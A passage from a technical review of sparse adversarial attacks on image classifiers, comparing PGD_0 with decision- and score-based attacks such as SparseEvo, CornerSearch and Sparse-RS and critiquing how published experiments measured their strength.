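### Pixels that work only in combination

In the examples so far, each pixel has its own effect on the loss. Networks also contain units that respond only to combinations. A common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose two pixels feed such a unit and raise the loss by

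8 · max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1.5).

Fully changing only one of the two pixels does not affect the loss, because the sum reaches only 1. Changing both raises the loss by 4. Two other pixels each raise the loss by 0.5 when fully changed, and the budget is two pixels.

At the original image, the gradient is 0 for the first two pixels and 0.5 for the others. PGD_0 chooses the weaker pair, raises the loss by 1 and stays there. Step size makes no difference, because a zero gradient multiplied by any step size is still zero. The gradient is correct, but it describes only the effect of small changes, and small changes to the first two pixels have no effect.

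A restart can find the stronger pair if it begins with both pixels changed far enough. On a 32 by 32 image with a budget of 20 pixels, a uniformly random support contains a particular pair about once in 2,760 attempts. A real network may have many pairs that work, so the odds could be much better, but ten restarts still cover a tiny part of the possible combinations.

Attackers who see only scores also have trouble with this example. Changing either pixel of the strong pair alone has no effect, so testing pixels one at a time does not reveal the pair, and a random search that swaps one pixel at a time gets no improvement from adding the first. Combinations like this can explain why PGD_0 misses the true minimum, but they do not by themselves explain why a black-box attack would do better than PGD_0. The saturating pixels in the previous example explain that more directly.

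### Published explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations for PGD_0's failures. Vo and colleagues stress that minimizing the number of changed pixels is NP-hard, but this applies to their own decision-based attack as much as to PGD_0, so it cannot explain why one does better than the other. They also report that decision-based attacks designed for dense perturbations work poorly when a projection is added to make the perturbations sparse. This suggests that projection can discard much of what made a perturbation effective, although those attacks, unlike PGD_0, have no gradients to guide the next step.

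Zhong and Liu similarly argue that projection onto the sparse set often takes an update far from the direction of the gradient, which is why sparse gradient attacks can fail on models that are still vulnerable. Some deviation is unavoidable. If the gradient has the same size at all 50,176 pixels of an image and an attack keeps 50 of them, the angle between the gradient and the sparse step is about 88 degrees. A large angle is not enough to show that something went wrong, because the best sparse step on a linear model can have the same angle. The cycling example is better evidence that projection can be harmful, because removing a changed pixel there cancels its whole contribution at once and lowers the loss.

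Zhong and Liu also say that PGD_0 is very likely to get trapped in local maxima, which are images that no small permitted change can improve. They say this in their review of earlier attacks and give no test of PGD_0 there to support it. It is easy to prove that such maxima exist. Once an attack has changed exactly k pixels, a small adjustment cannot change another pixel without exceeding the budget, and it cannot return a changed pixel to its original colour. Every permitted image very close to the current one therefore changes the same k pixels. So for any set of k pixels, the best colouring is a local maximum, provided that it changes all of them. With a budget of 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, there could be trillions of these maxima.

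PGD_0 can leave one of these maxima if its step is large enough to reach a different support. In 2019, Croce and Hein designed CornerSearch to sample whole sets of pixels because a search that adds pixels one at a time, always taking the most effective one, does badly if the first pixels are poorly chosen. They were discussing score-based searches, but PGD_0 with small steps has the same weakness.

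Croce and colleagues attribute PGD_0's inaccuracy to the discrete structure of the set of sparse images, which they say does not suit continuous optimisation. Their main experiments show that PGD_0 misses perturbations that random search finds, but do not isolate the cause. Two of their other tests bear on the cause more directly. In the first, attacks could change only a border two pixels wide around an ImageNet photograph, so they did not have to choose positions. A gradient attack fooled both tested networks on every image, while their random search, with 10,000 queries, succeeded on 90.2% of images for one network and 94.0% for the other. In the second, the attacks also had to choose where to place a 20 by 20 patch, and the gradient attack still succeeded more often, by 98.3% to 87.8% on one network and 82.2% to 79.5% on the other.

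Gradients worked very well when the attacker had to choose only colours, and they still beat random search when there was a single position to choose. On the same two networks, PGD_0 fell behind random search when the changed pixels could be anywhere. This supports the idea that choosing the pixels is the hard part. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the border and the patch contain many more pixels than the sparse budgets allow, and the gradient attacks differed.

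Gradient attacks can still outperform random search under a discrete constraint, however. Croce and colleagues also tested targeted attacks that could change up to 150 channel values. The white-box attack PDPGD, which encourages sparsity with a penalty instead of PGD_0's projection onto k pixels, succeeded on 92.8% and 94.2% of images for the two networks. Random search reached 90.8% and 80.0% with 100,000 queries under the same limit. At least some of PGD_0's failures may therefore come from how it handles the limit, and a different gradient attack could do better.

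## PGD_0 as the ideal case for decision-based attacks

In 2022, Vo and colleagues published SparseEvo, a decision-based sparse attack, and used PGD_0 as an "ideal case baseline" for it. PGD_0 starts at or near the original image and changes pixels until the model errs, whereas SparseEvo starts from an image the model already misclassifies and restores original pixels for as long as the model stays wrong.

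### How SparseEvo removes changes

A targeted attack starts from a randomly chosen photograph of the target class that the model classifies correctly. For an untargeted attack, Vo and colleagues turn scattered values in the original image fully dark or fully bright (salt-and-pepper noise) until the model misclassifies it.

SparseEvo then decides only which pixels to take from the starting image. A candidate solution is a binary mask v with one entry per pixel, and it produces the image

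x̃ᵢ = (1 − vᵢ) xᵢ + vᵢ x′ᵢ,

where xᵢ is the original colour of pixel i and x′ᵢ is its colour in the starting image. If vᵢ is 1, the pixel takes the starting image's colour in all three channels. SparseEvo never looks for a better colour. A candidate's score is its l2 distance from the original image if it fools the model, and infinity if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

The attack keeps a population of ten candidates. Each begins as the full starting image with a random 0.4% of the pixels restored, which is 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet. Each iteration then creates one new candidate and uses one query to evaluate it. Recombination mixes two random members of the population, taking each mask entry from either one with equal probability, and multiplies the result by the best mask so far. Mutation then restores a small random share of the pixels that are still changed, ranging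 from 4% in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.1% in targeted attacks on ImageNet. Selection replaces the worst member of the population with the new candidate if the new candidate's score is lower.

Here is one iteration on an image with eight pixels.

| Mask | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random candidate A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
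| Random candidate B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture of A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplied by the best | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After mutation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new candidate changes four pixels, compared with seven for the best one so far. If the model still misclassifies the image, the new candidate becomes the best.

Because of the multiplication, a new candidate can only change pixels that the best candidate also changes, and it gives them the same colours. Its l2 distance from the original therefore can't be larger, so every new candidate that fools the model is at least as good as the current best. Once the best candidate leaves a pixel unchanged, all later candidates do too, so the run can no longer find a very sparse solution that needs to change that pixel. Early choices persist in SparseEvo much as they do in PGD_0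 with small steps.

### Pointwise, the earlier black-box attack

Vo and colleagues compared SparseEvo with Pointwise, which they believe was the first decision-based sparse attack. Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced Pointwise in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) to test their own robust classifier. Pointwise also starts from a misclassified image, but it restores one randomly chosen channel value per query and keeps the change if the model still misclassifies the image.

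This works well on small grey-scale images. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) notes that Pointwise changed a median of 9 pixels on an undefended MNIST network, while the white-box l0 attack by Carlini and Wagner changed a mean of 8.5, and concludes that the two are comparably effective. The comparison is only rough because one figure is a median and the other is a mean.

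On large colour images, Pointwise runs out of queries. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 channel values, and 20,000 queries can test only 13.3% of them. Even if every restoration succeeded, the chance of restoring all three channels of any one pixel would be 0.133³, or about 0.23%, so 99.77% of the pixels would still count as changed. In targeted attacks on ImageNet with 20,000 queries, Vo and colleagues measured a median of 99.75% of pixels changed. With 10,000 queries, the calculation and the measurement both give 99.97%. Because Pointwise could test so few values, its failure on these images reveals little about how well it chooses pixels.

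Vo and colleagues also tried restoring several values per query. On 100 pairs of ImageNet images, groups of eight worked best, but they left an average of 35% of the pixels changed after 20,000 queries, compared with 1% for SparseEvo. Eight was the smallest group size they tested that could cover all 150,528 values within the budget, using 18,816 queries. Groups of 128 made faster progress at first but still left 52% changed, probably because the other 127 values can't be restored if the group contains a single value that must stay changed for the attack to succeed.

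### How Vo and colleagues compared the attacks

Vo and colleagues attacked three normally trained models: a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (95.28% test accuracy), and a ResNet-50 (76.15%) and a ViT-B/16 (77.91%) on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them by attention instead of convolution.

The evaluation used 1,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 and 200 from ImageNet, spread evenly over the classes. The targeted attacks paired each CIFAR-10 image with all nine other classes and each ImageNet image with five random ones, for totals of 9,000 and 1,000 attacks. On CIFAR-10, SparseEvo and Pointwise could make at most 500 queries per untargeted attack and 2,000 per targeted attack. On ImageNet, the limits were 5,000 and 20,000.

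PGD_0 had no limit on how often it could run the model. Vo and colleagues ran it at several pixel budgets and kept the best results. They do not list the budgets or give PGD_0's step size, iterations or restarts. The spacing of the budgets matters because PGD_0 normally uses all the pixels it may change. If it can fool the model with 40 pixels but the only budgets tested are 36 and 72, the recorded result is 72. Vo and colleagues also do not describe the loss for their targeted attacks, which had to differ from Croce and Hein's untargeted loss.

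PGD_0 can change a pixel to any colour, while SparseEvo has only one colour available for each pixel. PGD_0 can therefore produce every image that SparseEvo can at the same budget. But SparseEvo starts with an advantage in targeted attacks, because its first image is one that the model already assigns to the target class.

### Median pixel counts

The table gives the median number of changed pixels at the full query budgets, with the median sparsity in brackets. The ImageNet results are for ResNet-50, and the query budgets do not apply to PGD_0.

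| Attack setting | PGD_0 | SparseEvo | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, 500 queries | 6 (0.0059) | 5 (0.0049) | 8 (0.0078) |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 5,000 queries | 25 (0.0005) | 40 (0.0008) | 60 (0.0012) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 2,000 queries | 72 (0.0703) | 26 (0.0251) | 805 (0.7863) |
| ImageNet, targeted, 20,000 queries | 306 (0.0061) | 381 (0.0076) | 50,051 (0.9975) |

On ImageNet, PGD_0 needed fewer pixels than SparseEvo, whose median was about 60% higher in untargeted attacks and 25% higher in targeted ones. Rounding affects the untargeted comparison slightly, since PGD_0's sparsity of 0.0005 could mean 23 to 27 pixels and SparseEvo's 0.0008 could mean 38 to 42.

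On CIFAR-10, SparseEvo needed a lower median number of pixels than PGD_0 in both settings, so it must have needed fewer pixels in at least some attacks. In those attacks, PGD_0 missed a sparser solution that SparseEvo found using only labels and a restricted choice of colours.

The targeted CIFAR-10 result is the most striking, with 72 pixels for PGD_0 and 26 for SparseEvo, but a later experiment did not reproduce it. *RLGPA* reports the same attacks on another ResNet-18 with 100 CIFAR-10 images, where the targeted median sparsity was 0.0156 (16 pixels) for PGD_0 and 0.0181 (about 19 pixels) for SparseEvo. The sparsity figures count channel values, so the conversion to pixels assumes that an attack changes all three channels of each pixel it alters. If PGD_0 had changed only one channel per pixel, its median would be 48 pixels, still well below 72.

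The two experiments used different networks and images, but PGD_0's untargeted medians were almost the same, at 6 and 7 pixels. A large difference in the networks' robustness would probably have affected these medians too. The 72-pixel result more likely depends on how Vo and colleagues ran the targeted version of PGD_0.

SparseEvo's own results are not minimums either. Its untargeted median on CIFAR-10 was already 5 pixels after 200 queries, and on ImageNet it was already 40 after 2,000. In a targeted test on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, the mean sparsity stayed at 0.025 from 2,000 queries to 20,000. One would expect this from a search that can only remove pixels. Once it can't easily remove any more, extra queries help little, and the attacker would do better to start again from a different image.

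### The threshold behind the success rates

Vo and colleagues base their claim that SparseEvo is comparable to PGD_0 mainly on attack success rates. At the full query budgets in the table above, both attacks succeeded between 99.0% and 100% of the time in all four settings. An attack counts as successful only if its sparsity is below a threshold. The paper does not state the threshold for these figures, but its other results narrow it down.

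For targeted attacks on ImageNet with 10,000 queries, SparseEvo had a median sparsity of 0.0511 and a success rate of 48.5%. The sparsity threshold for success is not stated, but it must be below the median because fewer than half of the attacks met it. It is probably not much below 0.03, since in a separate test on 100 images SparseEvo succeeded in 33.2% of attacks at a threshold of 0.02 and 47.2% at 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 would fit and would allow about 2,500 changed pixels, roughly eight times PGD_0's median of 306.

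The threshold for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 must be different and above 0.0703 (more than 72 of the 1,024 pixels), because PGD_0 had a median of 0.0703 there and a success rate of 99.8%. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, SparseEvo had a success rate of 99.0%, which is far above the 83% it reached at 0.002 in the 100-image test and close to the 100% it reached at 0.004. This suggests a threshold of around 0.004 (about 200 pixels) or more.

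At such loose thresholds, the attacks' success rates barely differ. In the targeted CIFAR-10 test, they were 99.8% for PGD_0 and 99.6% for SparseEvo, although one median was nearly three times the other. Success rates differ widely at stricter thresholds. *RLGPA* gives these success rates for targeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images with ResNet-50.

| Sparsity threshold | PGD_0 | SparseEvo, 20,000 queries |
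|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (501 pixels) | 97.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.005 (250 pixels) | 73.5% | 29.0% |

SparseEvo's median sparsity was 0.0070, slightly better than the original 0.0076, so a weaker run of SparseEvo does not explain the gap. PGD_0 improved more, from 0.0061 to 0.0037. For targeted attacks on this network, SparseEvo matched PGD_0 only when the attacks could change many more pixels than PGD_0 usually needed.

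### Accuracy at fixed pixel budgets

Vo and colleagues also measured the accuracy that remained on 100 ImageNet images when untargeted attacks could change up to 100 or 200 pixels.

| Model and sparsity | PGD_0 | SparseEvo, 2,000 queries | SparseEvo, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 0.002 (100 pixels) | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| ResNet-50, 0.004 (200 pixels) | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16, 0.002 (100 pixels) | 31% | 45% | 35% |
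| ViT-B/16, 0.004 (200 pixels) | 14% | 25% | 7% |

They describe SparseEvo with 2,000 queries as similar to PGD_0 on ResNet-50. That is reasonable at 200 pixels, but at 100 pixels four times as many images survived SparseEvo as survived PGD_0. On the vision transformer, SparseEvo with 5,000 queries was slightly less effective than PGD_0 at 100 pixels and more effective at 200.

With only 100 images, some of these differences could be chance. If the two results came from independent samples of n images, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the standard error of their difference would be

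√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For ResNet-50 at 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, PGD_0 leads by 12 percentage points, or 2.8 standard errors of 4.3 points each. For the vision transformer at 200 pixels, SparseEvo leads by 7 points, or 1.6 standard errors, and two equally strong attacks would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

The samples are not independent, though, because both attacks were run on the same images. A paired test uses only the images on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. On the vision transformer, 14 images survived PGD_0 and 7 survived SparseEvo, but the paper does not report how many survived both. If all 7 were among the 14, SparseEvo alone succeeded on 7 images and PGD_0 alone on none. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of 1.6%. If the two groups did not overlap, the split was 14 to 7,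 and the probability is 19%. For ResNet-50 at 100 pixels, the same calculation gives between 0.05% and 1.7%, so PGD_0's lead there is unlikely to be due to chance, whatever the overlap.

SparseEvo's lead on the vision transformer is therefore weak evidence that it is the stronger attack on such models in general. *RLGPA* found that the two performed about equally on 200 images at a sparsity of 0.005, with success rates of 93.0% for SparseEvo and 91.5% for PGD_0. At a sparsity of 0.001, or 50 pixels, PGD_0 was clearly ahead, with a success rate of 46.5% compared with 30.0% for SparseEvo.

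But the 100-image test does show that PGD_0 was not optimal. On at least seven of the images, SparseEvo fooled the vision transformer within 200 pixels and PGD_0 did not. Sampling error does not affect this conclusion, which is only about those images.

Vo and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They say PGD_0's projection may not leave the best direction for the next gradient step, so even with full access to the model, PGD_0 may return only an approximation and may not always be an upper bound on attack performance. They cite the untargeted attacks on the vision transformer as the main example, but their targeted results on CIFAR-10 show the problem more clearly.

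The comparison with PGD_0 is therefore more informative when PGD_0 wins. Its lead on ResNet-50 at 100 pixels proves that SparseEvo missed solutions on at least 12 images. A tie or a win for SparseEvo does not show how far either attack is from the true minimum.

### Adding a pixel projection to HopSkipJump

Changing its projection can turn PGD into a sparse attack, and the same might be true of a decision-based attack. Vo and colleagues tried this with HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack that estimates a gradient from the labels the model returns. HopSkipJump is designed to keep the l2 or l-infinity distance small, and it normally changes the whole image.

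Each iteration of l0-HopSkipJump first produces a misclassified image, as standard HopSkipJump does. The attack then sorts the pixels by how much they differ from the original, uses binary search to look for the smallest number k of changed pixels that still fools the model, and restores the rest. The next iteration starts from this sparser image.

The table shows the mean sparsity in targeted attacks on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images.

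| Queries | l0-HopSkipJump | SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.027 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 0.94 | 0.025 |

After 20,000 queries, l0-HopSkipJump changed 94% of the pixels on average, more than after 500. The average could not have risen if the attack had kept the sparsest successful image for each pair, so these figures appear to describe the latest image instead of the best one. Keeping the best would have given an average of 82% or lower, still far behind SparseEvo.

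Vo and colleagues offer two explanations. The one that fits the results better is that each new HopSkipJump step changes the whole image and undoes the sparsity that the projection had just achieved. Unlike PGD_0, HopSkipJump can only estimate the gradient that indicates which changes matter most, and it minimises l2 distance, which favours small changes to many pixels. The other explanation is that finding k takes many queries at every iteration, but this is probably a small part of the problem, because a binary search over 1,024 pixels needs only about ten queries.

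The binary search assumes that if k pixels are enough to fool the model, any larger number is too. But on a neural network, changing one more pixel can bring back the correct label, so the search may miss a much smaller k.

According to the appendix, the attack keeps the pixels that differ least from the original image, whereas PGD_0 does roughly the opposite and keeps those with the largest gains. If the appendix is accurate, the attack discarded the largest changes, and its failure is weak evidence about what an l0 projection could do for HopSkipJump. If the wording is a mistake, the experiment is fairer, but it still tests only one dense attack and one way of projecting it.

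### Other comparisons with white-box attacks

Before SparseEvo, *GeoDA* (2020) compared a sparse decision-based attack with SparseFool on ImageNet. SparseFool changed a median of 0.23% of the pixels. GeoDA, the black-box attack, changed about 3%, roughly 13 times as many, even though SparseFool is weak on some models.

*RLGPA* introduced an attack that, like SparseEvo, starts from a misclassified image and restores original values. It restores them in groups, and a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the group size and the order in which to test the groups, using what it has learned from earlier images. The paper describes the attack's sparsity as comparable to that of the white-box attacks PGD_0 and σ-zero.

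But RLGPA restores individual channel values, so a low sparsity by its measure doesn't necessarily mean that few pixels changed. The table shows the converted median results at the full query budgets, again on the assumption that PGD_0 changes all three channels of each pixel.

| Attack setting | PGD_0, pixels | RLGPA, channel values | RLGPA, possible pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 7 | 8 | 3 to 8 |
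| CIFAR-10, targeted | 16 | 26 | 9 to 26 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 25 | 60 | 20 to 60 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 186 | 512 | 171 to 512 |

PGD_0's result lies within the possible range in every row, so we can't tell from these medians which attack changes fewer pixels. RLGPA's sparsity was lower than PGD_0's in all four settings, but some or all of that advantage could come from how the paper counts.

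The result also depends on the choice of reference. On ImageNet, RLGPA matched PGD_0 by the paper's measure but needed about four times as many changes as σ-zero. The median sparsity of σ-zero was 0.0001 in untargeted attacks and 0.0009 in targeted ones, compared with 0.0004 and 0.0034 for RLGPA. The targeted version of σ-zero was adapted for the comparison, so a purpose-built attack might do better.

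In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) instead used PGD_0 as a competitor with the same number of steps. Their decision-based attack is for semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image and the attacker tries to make as many labels wrong as possible. They counted one black-box query as one gradient update and allowed 1,000 of either per image. PGD_0 had to divide its updates among five pixel budgets, with 20 restarts of 10 iterations at each.

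SegPAR often did better than PGD_0 and came close to the newer white-box attack Sparse-PGD. But this does not show that labels are as useful as gradients, because SegPAR adds pixels gradually and can draw on all 1,000 queries by the time it reaches its largest perturbation, while PGD_0 has only 200 updates at any one budget and starts over at each new budget. With only ten iterations per restart, PGD_0 also has little time to correct a poor choice of pixels. Song and colleagues conclude that segmentation still needs stronger white-box sparse attacks as baselines.

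Vo and colleagues' 2022 description of PGD_0 as the state-of-the-art white-box attack is out of date for image classification. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes Sparse-PGD as the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget. PGD_0's status was already doubtful for large images in 2022, given SparseFool's results on Restricted ImageNet.

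## Score-based attacks that outperform PGD_0

SparseEvo uses only predicted labels, but some attacks that use the model's scores have beaten PGD_0 on large images. CornerSearch beat it in Croce and Hein's 2019 test on Restricted ImageNet, but its first phase alone takes about 400,000 queries on an image of that size. Sparse-RS, a random search from Croce and colleagues, later beat PGD_0 on ImageNet and needed no more than 150 queries for at least half of the images.

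### CornerSearch

CornerSearch first changes one pixel at a time, setting it to each of the eight corners of the colour cube (black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow) and recording the model's scores after each change. This takes 8,192 queries for a 32 by 32 image and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 one. The attack stops if any of these one-pixel changes makes the model misclassify the image.

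Otherwise, it ranks the changes separately for each wrong class by that class's score minus the correct class's score, largest first. It also makes one more ranking, using whichever wrong class scores highest for each change.

The attack then combines changes from the top N places of a list. As Croce and Hein define it, the probability of drawing the change at rank i is

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1)/N².

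Drawing two ranks at random and keeping the better one gives the same distribution. With N = 500, the best 50 changes receive 19% of the draws and the best 250 receive 75%. CornerSearch applies k of these changes together, queries the model, and repeats this many times for every list. It starts with k = 2 and raises k by one whenever no combination works.

The attack draws each combination independently, so a poor one does not affect the next, and a computer can process many at once. But the ranking is based on each pixel's effect on the original image, so a pixel that matters only when another has also changed will rank low.

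When Croce and colleagues ran CornerSearch on ImageNet, it used about 600,000 queries per image. It made 401,408 queries for ranking, then tested 200 combinations for each of the 1,000 classes.

### How Sparse-RS works

Sparse-RS does not rank the pixels. Its version for scattered pixels chooses k positions at random and gives each one a random corner colour. Every iteration then takes four steps:

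1. Remove a few randomly chosen pixels from the support, which returns them to their original colours.
2. Add the same number of new pixels, also chosen at random, each with a random corner colour.
3. Query the model on the resulting image.
4. Keep the new image if the loss has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. If the correct class scores 9.1 and the highest wrong score is 6.3, the margin is 2.8. A swap that changes the scores to 9.0 and 6.6 lowers the margin to 2.4, so the attack keeps the swap. Once the margin is negative, the model is wrong and the attack stops.

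The number of swapped pixels shrinks on a fixed schedule. These are the numbers for untargeted ImageNet attacks with k = 50 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Iterations | Pixels swapped |
|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 7 or 8 |
| 50 to 199 | 4 |
| 200 to 499 | 3 |
| 500 to 999 | 2 or 3 |
| 1,000 to 1,999 | 2 |
| 2,000 to 3,999 | 1 or 2 |
| 4,000 onwards | 1 |

Croce and colleagues also tried constant swap sizes. Small swaps still gave a high success rate but took more queries, while the largest clearly lowered the success rate. Large swaps explore quickly at first, but once most of the support is useful, they usually remove something the attack needs.

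Sparse-RS cannot cycle between supports as PGD_0 can, because it rejects any swap that makes the result worse. It can also replace a pixel as soon as it finds one that lowers the margin more, no matter how much the old pixel's value has changed.

Sparse-RS can still get stuck. A pixel that stays in the support keeps its colour, so the attack can recolour it only by removing it and drawing it again later. With k = 50 on a 224 by 224 image, the last 6,000 queries also test only 0.03% of the roughly 20 million ways to swap one pixel and colour the new one, so the search can succeed only if many different supports work.

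### The ImageNet test

Croce and colleagues attacked two normally trained networks, VGG-16-BN and ResNet-50, on 500 ImageNet validation images. Each attack could change 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. Every black-box attack except CornerSearch could make 10,000 queries. The table gives the robust error, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Access | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
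| PGD_0 with estimated gradients | scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| CornerSearch, 600,000 queries, 100 images | scores | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD_0 | gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Robust error includes images that the model gets wrong without an attack. Comparing these figures with the separately reported success rates gives 121 such images for VGG and 111 for ResNet. Of the 379 images that VGG classified correctly, PGD_0 fooled it on 314 and Sparse-RS on 370. Of the 389 that ResNet classified correctly, PGD_0 fooled it on 295 and Sparse-RS on 368.

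PGD_0 therefore missed an existing 50-pixel attack on at least 56 images for VGG and at least 73 for ResNet. It could have produced any of the images that Sparse-RS found, because it can use every colour and Sparse-RS can use only eight. Luck in the random search does not explain Sparse-RS's lead, since the standard deviation of its success rate over ten runs with different random seeds was 0.4 percentage points on VGG and 0.7 on ResNet.

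Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries on VGG and 150 on ResNet. When allowed to change 150 pixels, it fooled both networks on every correctly classified image, with a median of 25 queries on VGG and 49 on ResNet.

These results suggest that SparseEvo was further from the best possible attack than its distance from PGD_0 implies. At 100 pixels on a ResNet-50, SparseEvo failed on 17 of 100 images, while PGD_0 failed on 5. Croce and colleagues report that Sparse-RS succeeded on 99.7% of images at 100 pixels on their ResNet-50. The two tests used different images, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

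### True gradients or a better search

PGD_0 with estimated gradients uses the same projection as PGD_0 but estimates the gradients from the model's scores. True gradients helped a great deal: with them, PGD_0 succeeded on 128 more images against VGG and 147 more against ResNet. Random search, which also uses only scores, succeeded on 56 and 73 more images than PGD_0, so its better search more than compensated for the lack of gradients.

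The first of these gains is an imperfect measure of how much gradients help, because the attack only estimates them roughly. For each estimate, it adds a random noise pattern to the original image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the two losses. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions is typically about 89.9 degrees from the true gradient, so one pair of queries gives very little information about it. Croce and colleagues found that averaging more pairs per step gave similar success rates and used more queries.

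The step sizes also differed by a factor of 100. With estimated gradients, each step moved a channel value by 5 on average. With steps this large, PGD_0's projection selects pixels almost entirely from the latest noise pattern, so the attack almost draws a new random support at every step. It still fooled VGG on 186 of the 379 images, which is further evidence that many supports can produce a successful attack.

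A second pair of attacks in the same test shows how much repeated attempts can matter. JSMA-CE, adapted from an older saliency attack, repeatedly computes the gradient and changes the pixel where it is largest, until it has used the budget. With true gradients, its robust error was 42.6% on VGG and 39.6% on ResNet. A black-box version with estimated gradients did better, at 49.6% and 44.8%. The white-box version builds only one perturbation, while the black-box version tries a new set of 50 pixels after every ten queries, up to 1,000 sets in all.

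PGD_0 and Sparse-RS also use different losses. PGD_0 increases the cross-entropy, while Sparse-RS decreases the margin, which directly measures how close the model is to a mistake. This difference could explain part of Sparse-RS's lead. Running PGD_0 with the margin loss would show how much, but the paper does not include that test.

### Computing cost

PGD_0 ran for 2,000 iterations per image, ten times as many gradient steps as Croce and Hein's main 2019 test used at one budget. The appendix does not mention restarts. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, 2,000 iterations take about as much compute as 6,000 queries.

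Sparse-RS could use up to 10,000 queries but stopped when it succeeded, so it averaged 737 on VGG and 1,176 on ResNet, including the images on which it failed. PGD_0 would also need fewer than 6,000 queries if it stopped early. The paper gives no running times for this test, but the two attacks had budgets of the same order of magnitude, so PGD_0's result is probably not due to a lack of computation.

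A lack of restarts is a better explanation, since a longer run with small steps does not correct a poor early choice of pixels. Ten restarts of 200 iterations would have used the same amount of compute and might have found more successful supports. To match Sparse-RS on VGG, the restarts would have had to succeed on 56 of the 65 images that PGD_0 missed.

PGD_0 outperformed CornerSearch here, although it had been far behind on Restricted ImageNet in 2019. The classifiers, budgets and settings all changed between the tests, and CornerSearch ran on only 100 images in the second. Still, the reversal is a reason not to treat "PGD_0" as a single standard, since its strength depends on how it is run.

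### The claim to beat every white-box attack

Croce and colleagues say Sparse-RS outperforms all black-box and white-box attacks in this test. For pixel budgets, the only white-box attacks they tested were PGD_0 and JSMA-CE. The stronger PDPGD has a version that counts pixels, but the software library they used did not include that version, so they compared PDPGD with Sparse-RS only on channel values.

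With a budget of 50 channel values, the lead was much smaller. Sparse-RS reached a robust error of 92.8% on VGG and 88.8% on ResNet, compared with 89.6% and 87.2% for PDPGD. The gap is 16 images out of 500 on VGG and 8 on ResNet. If the two attacks' results came from independent samples, these gaps would be about 1.8 and 0.8 standard errors, and chance could easily produce the ResNet gap.

Sparse-RS is therefore clearly stronger than PGD_0 as Croce and colleagues ran it, but about as strong as the best gradient attack they tested. PDPGD outperformed Sparse-RS in targeted attacks on channel values.

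### Scattered pixels, patches and frames

The table compares targeted attacks using three kinds of sparse perturbation, with success rates for VGG and then ResNet. The attacker may change any 150 pixels, a 40 by 40 square placed anywhere in the image, or a border three pixels wide.

| Attack | 150 scattered pixels | 40 by 40 patch | 3-pixel border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, estimated gradients | 0.4%, 1.4% | 23.9%, 18.4% | 16.1%, 40.6% |
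| Gradient attack, true gradients | 62.8%, 67.8% | 99.4%, 94.8% | 100%, 100% |
| Random search | 98.2%, 95.6% | 72.7%, 55.6% | 65.7%, 88.0% |

The gradient attack for scattered pixels is PGD_0. For patches, it is LOAP, which updates the colours with ordinary PGD steps and then tests whether shifting the patch five pixels up, down, left or right would help. For borders, it is PGD restricted to the border pixels.

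Random search did better with 150 freely placed pixels than with a square of 1,600, while the gradient attacks did better with the square. A 40 by 40 patch has only 34,225 possible positions, while there are more than 10⁴⁴⁰ ways to choose 150 pixels from the image. But a patch also has 4,800 channel values to set. One gradient indicates how to improve all of them, whereas a random search has to find good values by trial and error.

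The query budget was 100,000 for scattered pixels and 50,000 for the other two, but this difference does not explain the pattern. With scattered pixels, random search had already reached about 90% on VGG and 80% on ResNet after 20,000 queries. A larger budget might still have narrowed its gap on patches. On ResNet, the median patch attack used 34,775 queries, so many runs were still unsuccessful late in the search.

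The results for scattered pixels also show the effects of gradients and search more clearly than the untargeted test did. The attack with estimated gradients redraws pixels almost at random, which rarely produces one particular class out of 1,000, so it nearly always failed. True gradients raised PGD_0's success rate by more than 60 percentage points, and Sparse-RS, which uses random search, scored about 35 points higher still on VGG and 28 on ResNet. Sparse-RS used the cross-entropy of the target class here, so the margin loss does not explain its advantage.

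These targeted results agree with the untargeted patch and border tests, where gradient-based attacks also outperformed random search when they did not have to choose scattered positions. PDPGD is still the exception, because it leads on scattered channel values.

### A multi-objective search

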